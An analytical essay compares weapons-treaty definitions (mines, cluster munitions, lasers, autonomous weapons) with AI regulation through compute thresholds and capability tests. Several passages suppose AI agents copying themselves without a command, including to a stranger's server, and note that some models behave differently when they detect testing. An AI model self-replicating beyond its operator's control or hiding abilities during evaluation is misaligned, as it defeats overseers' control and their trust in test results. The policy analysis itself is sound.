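| Incendiary weapons (1980) | "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury" | Smoke shells, flares and tracers; some munitions that combine fire with blast or fragments |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness | Lasers that blind incidentally |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" | Anti-vehicle mines that have anti-handling devices |
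| Cluster munitions (2008) | "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions" of under 20 kg each | Munitions with all five listed safety features; smoke, flare, electronic and air defence munitions |

The rules on incendiary weapons and lasers are protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Governments negotiated the other two treaties outside the CCW, after failing to agree on strong enough rules within it.

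### Lasers and white phosphorus

The 1995 protocol forbids states to use or transfer a laser weapon if causing permanent blindness is its only combat function or one of several. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the ban by giving the weapon a second function. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers can injure anyone who looks into the beam. The ban does not cover blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate use. The protocol requires only that states take feasible precautions against it, such as training.

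The protocol defines blindness numerically, as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. A person with such vision cannot make out from 20 feet what someone with normal sight can make out from 200. A laser that destroys only one eye does not cause blindness under this definition.

The design test was easy to apply to the weapons that worried governments in 1995. A Chinese manufacturer had advertised a portable laser as a way to injure enemy soldiers' eyes, which was clear evidence of what it was designed to do. The test does not cover a soldier who deliberately blinds people with a rangefinder, because rangefinders are not designed to blind. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had pressed for a ban on deliberate blinding as a method of war, which would have covered that soldier, but the final text does not include one.

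The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons restricts their use near civilians but does not ban them. It covers only weapons "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, and the word "primarily" has caused a long dispute over white phosphorus, which catches fire in air and can burn through flesh to the bone. Armies use it mainly to make smoke, so they can argue that the shells are not primarily designed to burn anyone.

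American troops in Fallujah in 2004 fired white phosphorus to drive insurgents out of their positions, and Israel fired it over populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009. Each Israeli shell scattered 116 pieces of burning felt, but Israel described the shells as smoke munitions. The protocol bound neither country at the time. Even if it had, both could have argued that its definition didn't cover their shells, because it classifies a shell by its primary design, even when soldiers use the shell for its fire.

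Campaigners and several governments want to replace "primarily designed" with a test based on effects. An effects test would cover white phosphorus, but it would need a threshold because most explosives also cause some burns. Armies with large stocks of white phosphorus smoke shells have little reason to agree to the change.

### What sets off a mine

The definition of an anti-personnel mine focuses on how it is triggered. The trigger is closely tied to the harm, because a mine can be set off by a child as well as a soldier and may still be live decades after a war. A Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier sets it off by remote control, but it becomes a prohibited mine if it is fitted with a tripwire, because the victim then sets it off.

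A 1996 CCW protocol covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The negotiators of the 1997 treaty removed "primarily" so that a state could not keep a mine by claiming that it was mainly for stopping vehicles. They still wanted to allow anti-vehicle mines, but armies often fit these with anti-handling devices, which explode if an enemy tries to lift the mine, so a person can set them off too. The treaty therefore exempts anti-vehicle mines with such devices. It defines the devices as ones that react when somebody tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

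The word "intentionally" leaves a gap that states have argued about ever since. An ordinary anti-vehicle mine needs a load of well over 100 kg to detonate, while many anti-personnel mines need less than 20 kg. But some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires, tilt rods or very sensitive pressure fuses that a farmer could set off by accident.

Many member states and the ICRC consider such a mine prohibited because a person's ordinary movement sets it off. Others, including Britain, France and Germany, have argued that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all. The treaty sets no minimum pressure for a fuse, so the two sides can agree on how a fuse works and still disagree about whether it is legal.

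The United States objected for a different reason. It packed anti-personnel mines with its anti-tank mines to keep enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines, and it wanted the treaty to treat these anti-personnel mines as anti-handling devices. The other negotiators refused, and the United States did not sign.

### Five conditions for a cluster munition

Cluster munitions harm civilians in two ways. They spread small bombs over a wide area during an attack, and some of the bombs fail to explode and remain dangerous afterwards. The 2008 treaty begins with a broad definition that covers nearly all of these weapons, and then excludes a munition only if it has all of the following features:

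- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

The limits on number and weight restrict the area that a munition can cover, and the sensor makes each bomb less likely to hit anything other than its target. The electronic features reduce the danger from bombs that fail to explode. A munition is lawful under this exclusion only if it meets all five conditions.

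The limit on the number of submunitions in each munition greatly reduces how many are left unexploded. One American launcher can fire 12 M26 rockets with 644 submunitions each, or 7,728 in total. If 5% fail to explode, about 386 are left on the ground. Twelve munitions with nine submunitions each would leave about five at the same failure rate.

Britain had wanted to keep a helicopter rocket with nine submunitions, few enough to meet the treaty's limit. But the treaty prohibits the rocket because each submunition weighs little more than a kilogram. It permits the German SMArt 155 artillery shell because the shell releases only two submunitions, both heavy, and each searches for an armoured vehicle.

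The United States preferred a limit on the failure rate. Its 2008 policy would have allowed cluster munitions after 2018 only if no more than 1% of their submunitions failed, but the United States dropped that deadline in 2017. A failure rate is the more direct measure of the danger that remains after an attack, but manufacturers measure it on test ranges. Trials had suggested that the Israeli M85 submunition, which has a self-destruction mechanism, would fail about 1% of the time, but it failed far more often in Lebanon in 2006. An inspector can count submunitions without predicting how they will behave on soft ground or after years in storage.

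Russia and China have also stayed outside the treaty. In 2011, the CCW's members tried to agree on a weaker alternative that would have banned only munitions made before 1980, but about 50 states rejected it as a step backwards.

### Autonomous weapons: a decade of argument over a few verbs

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, first informally and from 2017 in a group of governmental experts. They have spent much of that time on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the group, recommended focusing on the function that people hand over to the machine, selecting and engaging targets, rather than on how sophisticated its reasoning is. The United States repeated this advice in 2024, adding that technical criteria or "levels" of autonomy could become obsolete.

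Most delegations came to accept a functional approach, but they could not agree on which functions to include. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in September 2025 over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". The addition would narrow the definition, because a system would have to perform all three functions to be covered. If a human had already identified the kind of target, a state could argue that its weapon only selected and engaged targets, and so fell outside the text.

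The chair put "identify" back anyway. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he added a subparagraph to address this worry, so that a system is still covered if a human has only chosen the set of potential targets or their characteristics. The operative words in the resulting draft of 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), were "can identify, select, and engage a target".

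The cluster munitions treaty instead puts conditions in an exclusion, where each added condition makes the ban wider. Adding a condition to the main definition makes the ban narrower, so a drafter who lists more dangerous features there to sound thorough may exempt more systems.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the choice of verbs matters less than it seems, because neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated. People choose the target profile and decide how close a match must be. The article proposes looking instead at which of these tasks humans perform before launch. This is more informative, but an inspector would need to know how a particular unit planned its attack.

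### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other components that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to do this with fatal results and without an operator intervening.

India had proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". Ireland replied that this would create another loophole, and Mexico said that a reference to design would exclude a whole range of systems, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the characterisation did not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that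 "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

The experts thus rejected both the laser protocol's "specifically designed" and the incendiary protocol's "primarily designed". Their definition is broader as a result. Czechia worried that it could cover air and missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, which must react faster than a person can. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "capable" could also make a sensor count as part of a weapon system merely because it might supply targeting data.

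A system is not covered, however, if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that those people have identified. A category such as "tanks" is not enough if the system then decides which tanks to attack.

The SMArt 155 shell would probably fall on either side of this line, depending on its use. An officer who fires it at a tank column that a drone has just found has chosen the group, while one who fires it into a valley where tanks may be hiding leaves that choice to the shell's sensor. The same sensor helps to exempt the shell from the ban on cluster munitions, but it might also make the shell an autonomous weapon.

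Ireland and Brazil saw another loophole in this exclusion. A weapon could lie dormant for weeks after an officer chose its targets, and the officer's judgement might be out of date by then. The chair proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement to deal with such weapons.

The delegations also argued about the word "lethal". Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the text if it took off a civilian's leg without killing them. Australia wanted to cover weapons that can kill, even when somebody uses them non-lethally. The chair's reading supports Australia, since he said "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement.

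### Two tiers, and a conference without a mandate

The broad characterisation was tolerable partly because the report does not ban every system that fits it. Under what diplomats call the two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the July draft prohibited the use of systems whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other systems, the draft required human judgement and control, realistic testing and reliable performance. An air defence system could therefore fit the characterisation and still be lawful.

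The ICRC thought this mostly restated existing law, and it wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people as well. It borrowed the mine treaty's wording about the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, but applied it to systems "designed or used" in that way. The words "or used" would close the gap that white phosphorus and the rangefinder exposed, because an army could not defend an attack on people by saying the manufacturer had built the weapon to hit vehicles.

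The final report did not become stronger in this way. The United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The chair also deleted a paragraph that used "shall", because some delegations thought it sounded like a treaty. The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that Switzerland accepted his revised draft as a minimum, provided it kept clear prohibitions for some systems and effective regulation for others. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

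The CCW's review conference in November had to decide whether to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Russia had already said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal was weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, under the draft, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., that phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

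The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

The delegations had settled on a characterisation two months earlier, so the disagreement in November was about whether to have binding rules. They may have been able to agree on the characterisation because it committed them to so little. The chair repeatedly called paragraph 25 a "working characterisation", and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations. Czechia's concern about missile defences would be much harder to postpone if a breach had consequences. Supporters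 of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for mines and cluster munitions. This would let them write stricter definitions, but the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

### Applying the tests to AI

Design tests are weakest when an ability emerges from training without anyone planning it. Engineers choose a laser's power and wavelength for a particular task, and their drawings show that task. The records of a general AI model would correctly show that its developers designed an assistant, so a ban on systems "specifically designed" to help people make nerve agents would not apply. A ban on systems "primarily designed" for that purpose would be weaker still, because even a company that had noticed the ability could point to the millions of customers who use the model for something else.

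A design test could still cover a team that deliberately fine-tunes a model on weapons work. For other models, a drafter could treat the developer's knowledge of an ability as a substitute for design. A developer that finds an ability in its own tests and releases the model without removing or restricting that ability has made a decision, much like an army that fires white phosphorus knowing that it burns. The law would also have to require the tests, as it would under a ban on the capability.

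The expert group's phrase "capable of" avoids the question of intent. An AI law that used it would need some equivalent of the two tiers. A model's capability would determine whether the law covers it, and further conditions would determine whether it is illegal. Without those conditions, the law would have Czechia's problem on a larger scale, because so many of a model's dangerous abilities are dual-use.

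Effect tests also avoid relying on intent, but they need a measurable effect. Of the abilities that campaigners want to ban, self-replication is the best candidate for such a test because a second running copy is observable. A drafter could adapt the mine treaty's trigger test by asking what starts the copying. A system that copies itself only when its operator enters a command would resemble a Claymore mine fired by remote control, while one that starts copying by itself would resemble a Claymore set off by a tripwire.

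A mine's fuse responds in much the same way each time, but a model's behaviour varies. Suppose a model copies itself without a command in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. An inspector who watches 300 tasks has a 97% chance of never seeing it happen, because 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. The inspector would need to watch about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would copy itself about 100 times daily. The M85's record in Lebanon also suggests that a low rate in a test may not hold under conditions that the testers did not reproduce.

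A dispute like the one over sensitive fuses would also arise over the agent that copies itself to a stranger's server to keep a shop's website up. Like the states that defend their anti-vehicle mines, its developer could argue that the agent should be classified by its purpose. A law could rule out this argument by stating that copying is covered if a foreseeable event in normal use triggers it, whatever the developer intended.

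An effect test works much less well for AI that helps people build weapons. The effect is a weapon that somebody else may build months later, in a place the inspector does not know about. By the time anyone can measure that effect, the ban has failed, so regulators have to rely on uplift trials, which measure how much access to the AI improves people's ability to do such work.

A legislature could follow the cluster munitions treaty by banning every agent that can copy itself, then excluding those that meet all of several conditions. For example, the agent might have to run only on machines its operator controls, stay below a fixed number of copies, stop completely on a single command, and shut down each copy after a set time unless a person renews it. An inspector could check each condition separately, and the developer would have to show that its agent met them all. A shop that wants extra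 capacity for a busy weekend could qualify fairly easily.

This method depends on drafters knowing what they want to exempt. The negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty had a limited number of existing weapons to consider, and could check which ones each condition would exempt. Legislators have no comparable list of the useful things people will do with AI agents. The Wassenaar control on intrusion software had a list of exclusions but still covered much of the work of security researchers. A broad AI ban would need a quick way to add an exclusion its drafters had missed.

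### Weapons as discrete objects

The comparison with weapons is least reliable where it assumes that the banned item is a separate physical object. Mines are made in factories, identified by type number and kept in stores. States that joined the 1997 treaty had four years to destroy their stocks, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, so destroying the developer's copy proves very little once others have one.

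A weapon's design also limits how its behaviour can change. An engineer can dismantle one mine and learn how the others of that type work, and they will keep working that way unless somebody rebuilds them. What an AI model can do depends on the instructions, tools and extra training people give it. A permitted cluster munition has its safety features inside every submunition, while an agent's limit on copies may be in the scaffold, which anyone with the weights can replace. An exclusion based on such features would therefore suit a system that stays on its developer's servers better than a model whose weights are public.

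Definitions of autonomous weapons are beginning to have the same problem. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the chair replaced this with parts that operate together, which he thought meant the same thing. Sari disagrees, because in a military network one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. Anyone drafting a ban on AI agents would have to answer a similar question about a model from one company, a scaffold from another and tools that a customer connects, especially if none of them could perform the prohibited act alone.

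## Measurable stand-ins: compute limits, capability tests and technical annexes

The cluster munitions treaty avoids much of the argument about what a weapon is for by relying on the number and weight of the weapon's submunitions. Many arms control agreements similarly regulate a stand-in that an inspector can count, instead of the ability that worries the negotiators. For AI, the usual stand-in is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model.

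### The missile regime's two numbers

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial countries set up in 1987, restricts exports of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. Its members set thresholds for range and payload instead of defining "nuclear-capable". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a missile or drone belongs to Category I if it has a range of at least 300 km and can carry at least 500 kg, and there is a strong presumption that governments will refuse to export it. One that reaches 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg belongs to Category II, and officials decide case by case. The 500 kg threshold represented the weight of a fairly simple nuclear warhead.

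The two numbers depend on each other, because a missile flies farther with a lighter load. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km. The advertised range is too short for Category I, but the missile might fly 320 km with only 500 kg. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook on the regime, tells assessors to consider this trade-off, since a missile's capability may differ from its specifications and intended military use. The South African government's version of the rules commits officials to "take account of the ability to trade off range and payload".

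Even range and weight need careful definition. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is 82 pages long and defines "payload" separately for different kinds of rocket. The members also found that a payload limit set for nuclear warheads did not suit chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less, so they extended the controls to missiles with smaller payloads.

A numerical limit doesn't prevent reinterpretation either. In July 2020, the United States began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 km/h as Category II, partly to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal standard, not a treaty, according to the Center, so the other members had no legal way to stop this.

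### Tested "in an ABM mode"

Negotiators can also use an observable act as the stand-in for a capability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Both countries also had many systems for shooting down aircraft, and each worried that the other would upgrade them. The treaty forbade giving these systems the capability to counter long-range missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". The testing ban helped because each side could watch the other's tests, while satellite photographs could not show a capability.

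The treaty did not define the phrase. Shortly before signing, the United States said that it would count an interceptor if, for example, it flew against a target that followed the path of a long-range missile. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed a Soviet air defence radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles in flight. But test ranges also use radars for safety and measurement, so the tracking could have been innocent. The two governments agreed on a fuller definition in 1978 and added to it in 1985.

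By the 1990s the dispute was over defences against shorter-range missiles. A 1997 agreement would have allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 km per second, as long as nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 km per second or farther than 3,500 km. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

Banning tests worked as a substitute for banning the capability because no army would rely on an interceptor it had never tested. But an AI model can have a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for. An AI law that banned testing would therefore punish only the companies that look for dangerous abilities. Training is a better act to regulate, because no model can acquire an ability without it.

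### Thresholds for training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before starting. For most language models, a common approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of words in the training text) would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that limits compute. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, write that they would prefer to limit what trained systems can do. They chose compute because, they say, nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training. The draft is closely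 related to the treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Article IV* of that treaty uses the same numbers.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| MIRI draft, further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Ban |
| MIRI draft, whole training run | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption that the model is among the most capable, with extra duties |
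| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | Pause |
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Duties to publish and report, mostly for large companies |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify thresholds, and their outright bans begin at levels from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Their limit is low by current standards, since the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

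The unit needs a definition too, because chips can calculate at different levels of precision and a less precise operation takes less computing power. Under *Article II* of the book treaty, a developer must count its total operations or their equivalent at standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The MIRI draft connects its thresholds to equipment that inspectors can find. It requires owners of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023), or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that requires approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

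### Two kinds of presumption

A presumption is rebuttable if the accused may disprove the presumed fact, and conclusive if they may not.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is rebuttably presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the classification stands if the Commission finds that the argument lacks sufficient support.

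The Commission can designate a model even if it falls below 10^25. The provider may then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Mistakes in either direction can therefore be corrected, and the classification adds duties rather than banning the model.

Under the book treaty, if a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The MIRI draft has nearly the same clause, and neither text provides a way to rebut the assumption.

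Suppose a company trains a language model for translating legal documents, using 2 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, it could try to show that the finished model has no dangerous abilities. Under the treaty, it would have to make its case before training to the international authority, which may permit larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. If the company trained the model first, it would be in breach even if the model were harmless.

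Unlike the EU's presumption, which concerns the model's capabilities, the treaty's concerns the developer's intent. This removes the need to find evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email, but the presumption will often be false. Most developers who exceed 10^24 operations want a better product, and many have no interest in superintelligence. A false presumption may be acceptable between governments, where the purpose is to justify a quick response, but it would be unfair in the trial of an engineer. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury could have understood its instructions as a conclusive presumption of intent.

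A national law could avoid the problem by making unauthorised training above the limit an offence in itself. The prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer knew the approximate size of the run and knew that nobody had authorised it, regardless of the engineer's views on superintelligence.

### How a fixed limit drifts

Developers need less compute each year to produce a model of a given ability, because they find better algorithms and better training data. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at a fixed cap C achieves what would originally have taken:

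C × g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, then after three years a run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations can achieve what would originally have taken 10^24 × 3³ = 2.7 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold, even though the cap has not changed.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That estimate includes improvements in the training that follows a model's first long run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it combined the results for different levels of ability.

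| Yearly improvement | What a 10^24 run matches after three years | Cap needed after three years to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed below) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^22 |
| 3-fold (the 2024 study) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, lower figure) | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

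At Epoch AI's rate, the cap would have to fall to the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 within two years. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, 16 chips could do after three years what first took 432, so a limit equivalent to the original 16 would be less than one chip. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

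These estimates are weak evidence because developers often do not publish their training compute and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold, but its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". In a simpler example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. That comparison suggests an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

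Drift might also be slower under a ban than it has been without one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the largest gains came from innovations that help more as developers use more compute, and that limits on compute could make new innovations harder to find. Epoch AI calculates a 2.23-fold improvement per year from the paper's results for runs of about 10^23 operations. But this is a long extrapolation, because the underlying experiments used no more than 10^18 operations.

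Some of the past improvement also came from distilling large models into smaller ones. A ban would stop the supply of new large models to distill, but the existing ones would remain. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025. The weights of many of these models are public.

On the other hand, AI systems could speed up the research that makes training more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that progress kept accelerating in 49% of its model's simulations, even with no additional compute or human researchers. If this happened, the yearly improvement would keep growing, and a schedule based on past rates would fall behind. A drafter cannot pick one reliable rate from this evidence, but even the lowest figures make a limit fixed for ten years hard to defend.

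### Computing power spent after training

The missile regime accounts for the trade-off between range and payload, but AI laws generally count only one side of a similar trade-off. A developer can make a model more capable by training it for longer or by letting it work longer on each problem. The second method uses more inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined existing threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute.

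Suppose that giving a model 100 times as much inference compute improves its answers as much as 10 times as much training compute would. The real exchange rate varies by task. At this rate, after three years of threefold annual progress, a model trained at the 10^24 cap and given 100 times as much inference compute would match a 2.7 × 10^26 training run from the start of that period. Inference would account for about 41% of the gain, measured in powers of ten, and a regulator who counted only training compute would miss that part.

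Laws do count some of the work that follows the first training run. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, adds a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the compute total. But more training compute does not always mean a better model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

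Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, opens another gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10^25 operations would take only 3 × 10^23, which is below the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans whole training runs, though the developer would still need approval. A drafter could close the gap by adding the larger model's training compute to the distilled model's total, but an inspector would then have to find out which model supplied the outputs.

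A drafter could also copy the missile regime and require regulators to consider how far a developer could trade training for inference. Enforcement would be harder, because a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few. But Barnett points out that if a dangerous result takes a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

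*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is strong against a law that uses compute to define what is dangerous, but weaker against one that uses it to decide which models an official should examine, because the examination can correct the threshold's mistakes.

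### Capability tests as proof

That examination would normally include a capability test, which measures something much closer to the danger than compute does but comes after at least some of the training. The MIRI draft tries to reduce the delay by letting its technical body inspect partly trained versions of a model and pause training if they show worrying abilities.

The law has to say who does the testing. A developer knows its model best but has an interest in the result. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

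*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so the provider cannot see which questions the testers ask. It may appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

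Testers also need to know how hard to try to draw out a capability. A model may fail a task in an ordinary chat and succeed once somebody gives it tools, removes its refusals and lets it try 50 times. A statute that mentions only "testing" would let a developer stop after the chat. The statute could instead specify the testers' access to the model, their tools, the number of attempts and the budget, based on the resources a capable attacker could have.

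Even a thorough test misclassifies some models. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a prohibited ability, and a test flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag eight models that have the ability and four or five that don't, and it would miss two that do. About 64% of flagged models would therefore have the ability. That could justify refusing a licence until the developer provides more evidence, but it would not support a criminal conviction. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which can make false negatives more likely.

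A test written into a statute can become obsolete. GPT-3 answered fewer than half of MMLU's questions correctly, so a legislature in 2021 might have chosen a score of 80% as the threshold for a dangerously capable model. Gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a good laptop, now exceeds that score.

Developers can also tailor a model to a published test. They usually do this to raise its score, but under a ban they would have a reason to make it fail the official questions while keeping the underlying ability. Volkswagen did something comparable when it sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Regulators can keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but they should publish the method and some examples so that developers know what the law forbids.

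A composite score would make it easier to replace old tests, but whoever chose the mix of tests would in effect decide which company broke the law. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. A legal limit of 165 would have banned only Astra. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164, so the same limit would have banned Fable and allowed Astra.

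### Who may change the number

Because thresholds and tests go out of date, drafters often put them in a technical annex, a schedule that officials can change more easily than the main text. Procedures for amending these annexes differ in who decides, how quickly changes can be made, and in which direction the requirements can move.

| Text | Who makes the change | Main check or limit |
|---|---|---|
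| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members, on a recommendation from the executive council | One objection sends the proposal to the full conference |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object |
| MIRI draft | The head of the technical body, immediately if delay poses a security risk | The change lapses after 30 days without the executive council's approval |
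| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | The recommendations have no effect until the legislature acts |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, by regulation | The official can only raise thresholds |

The chemical convention's simplified procedure is open only to administrative and technical changes. A change is approved if no member objects within 90 days of the council's recommendation, and it normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified of the approval. Including evaluation, the process can take more than a year. That is tolerable for a list of chemicals, particularly as the convention's ban doesn't depend on the list. Delay matters more for a compute cap, because the cap determines what is legal. If what developers get out of each operation grew tenfold a year, it would roughly triple during the 180-day wait alone.

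The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without amending the Act itself, through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. This power is useful only if the Commission uses it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

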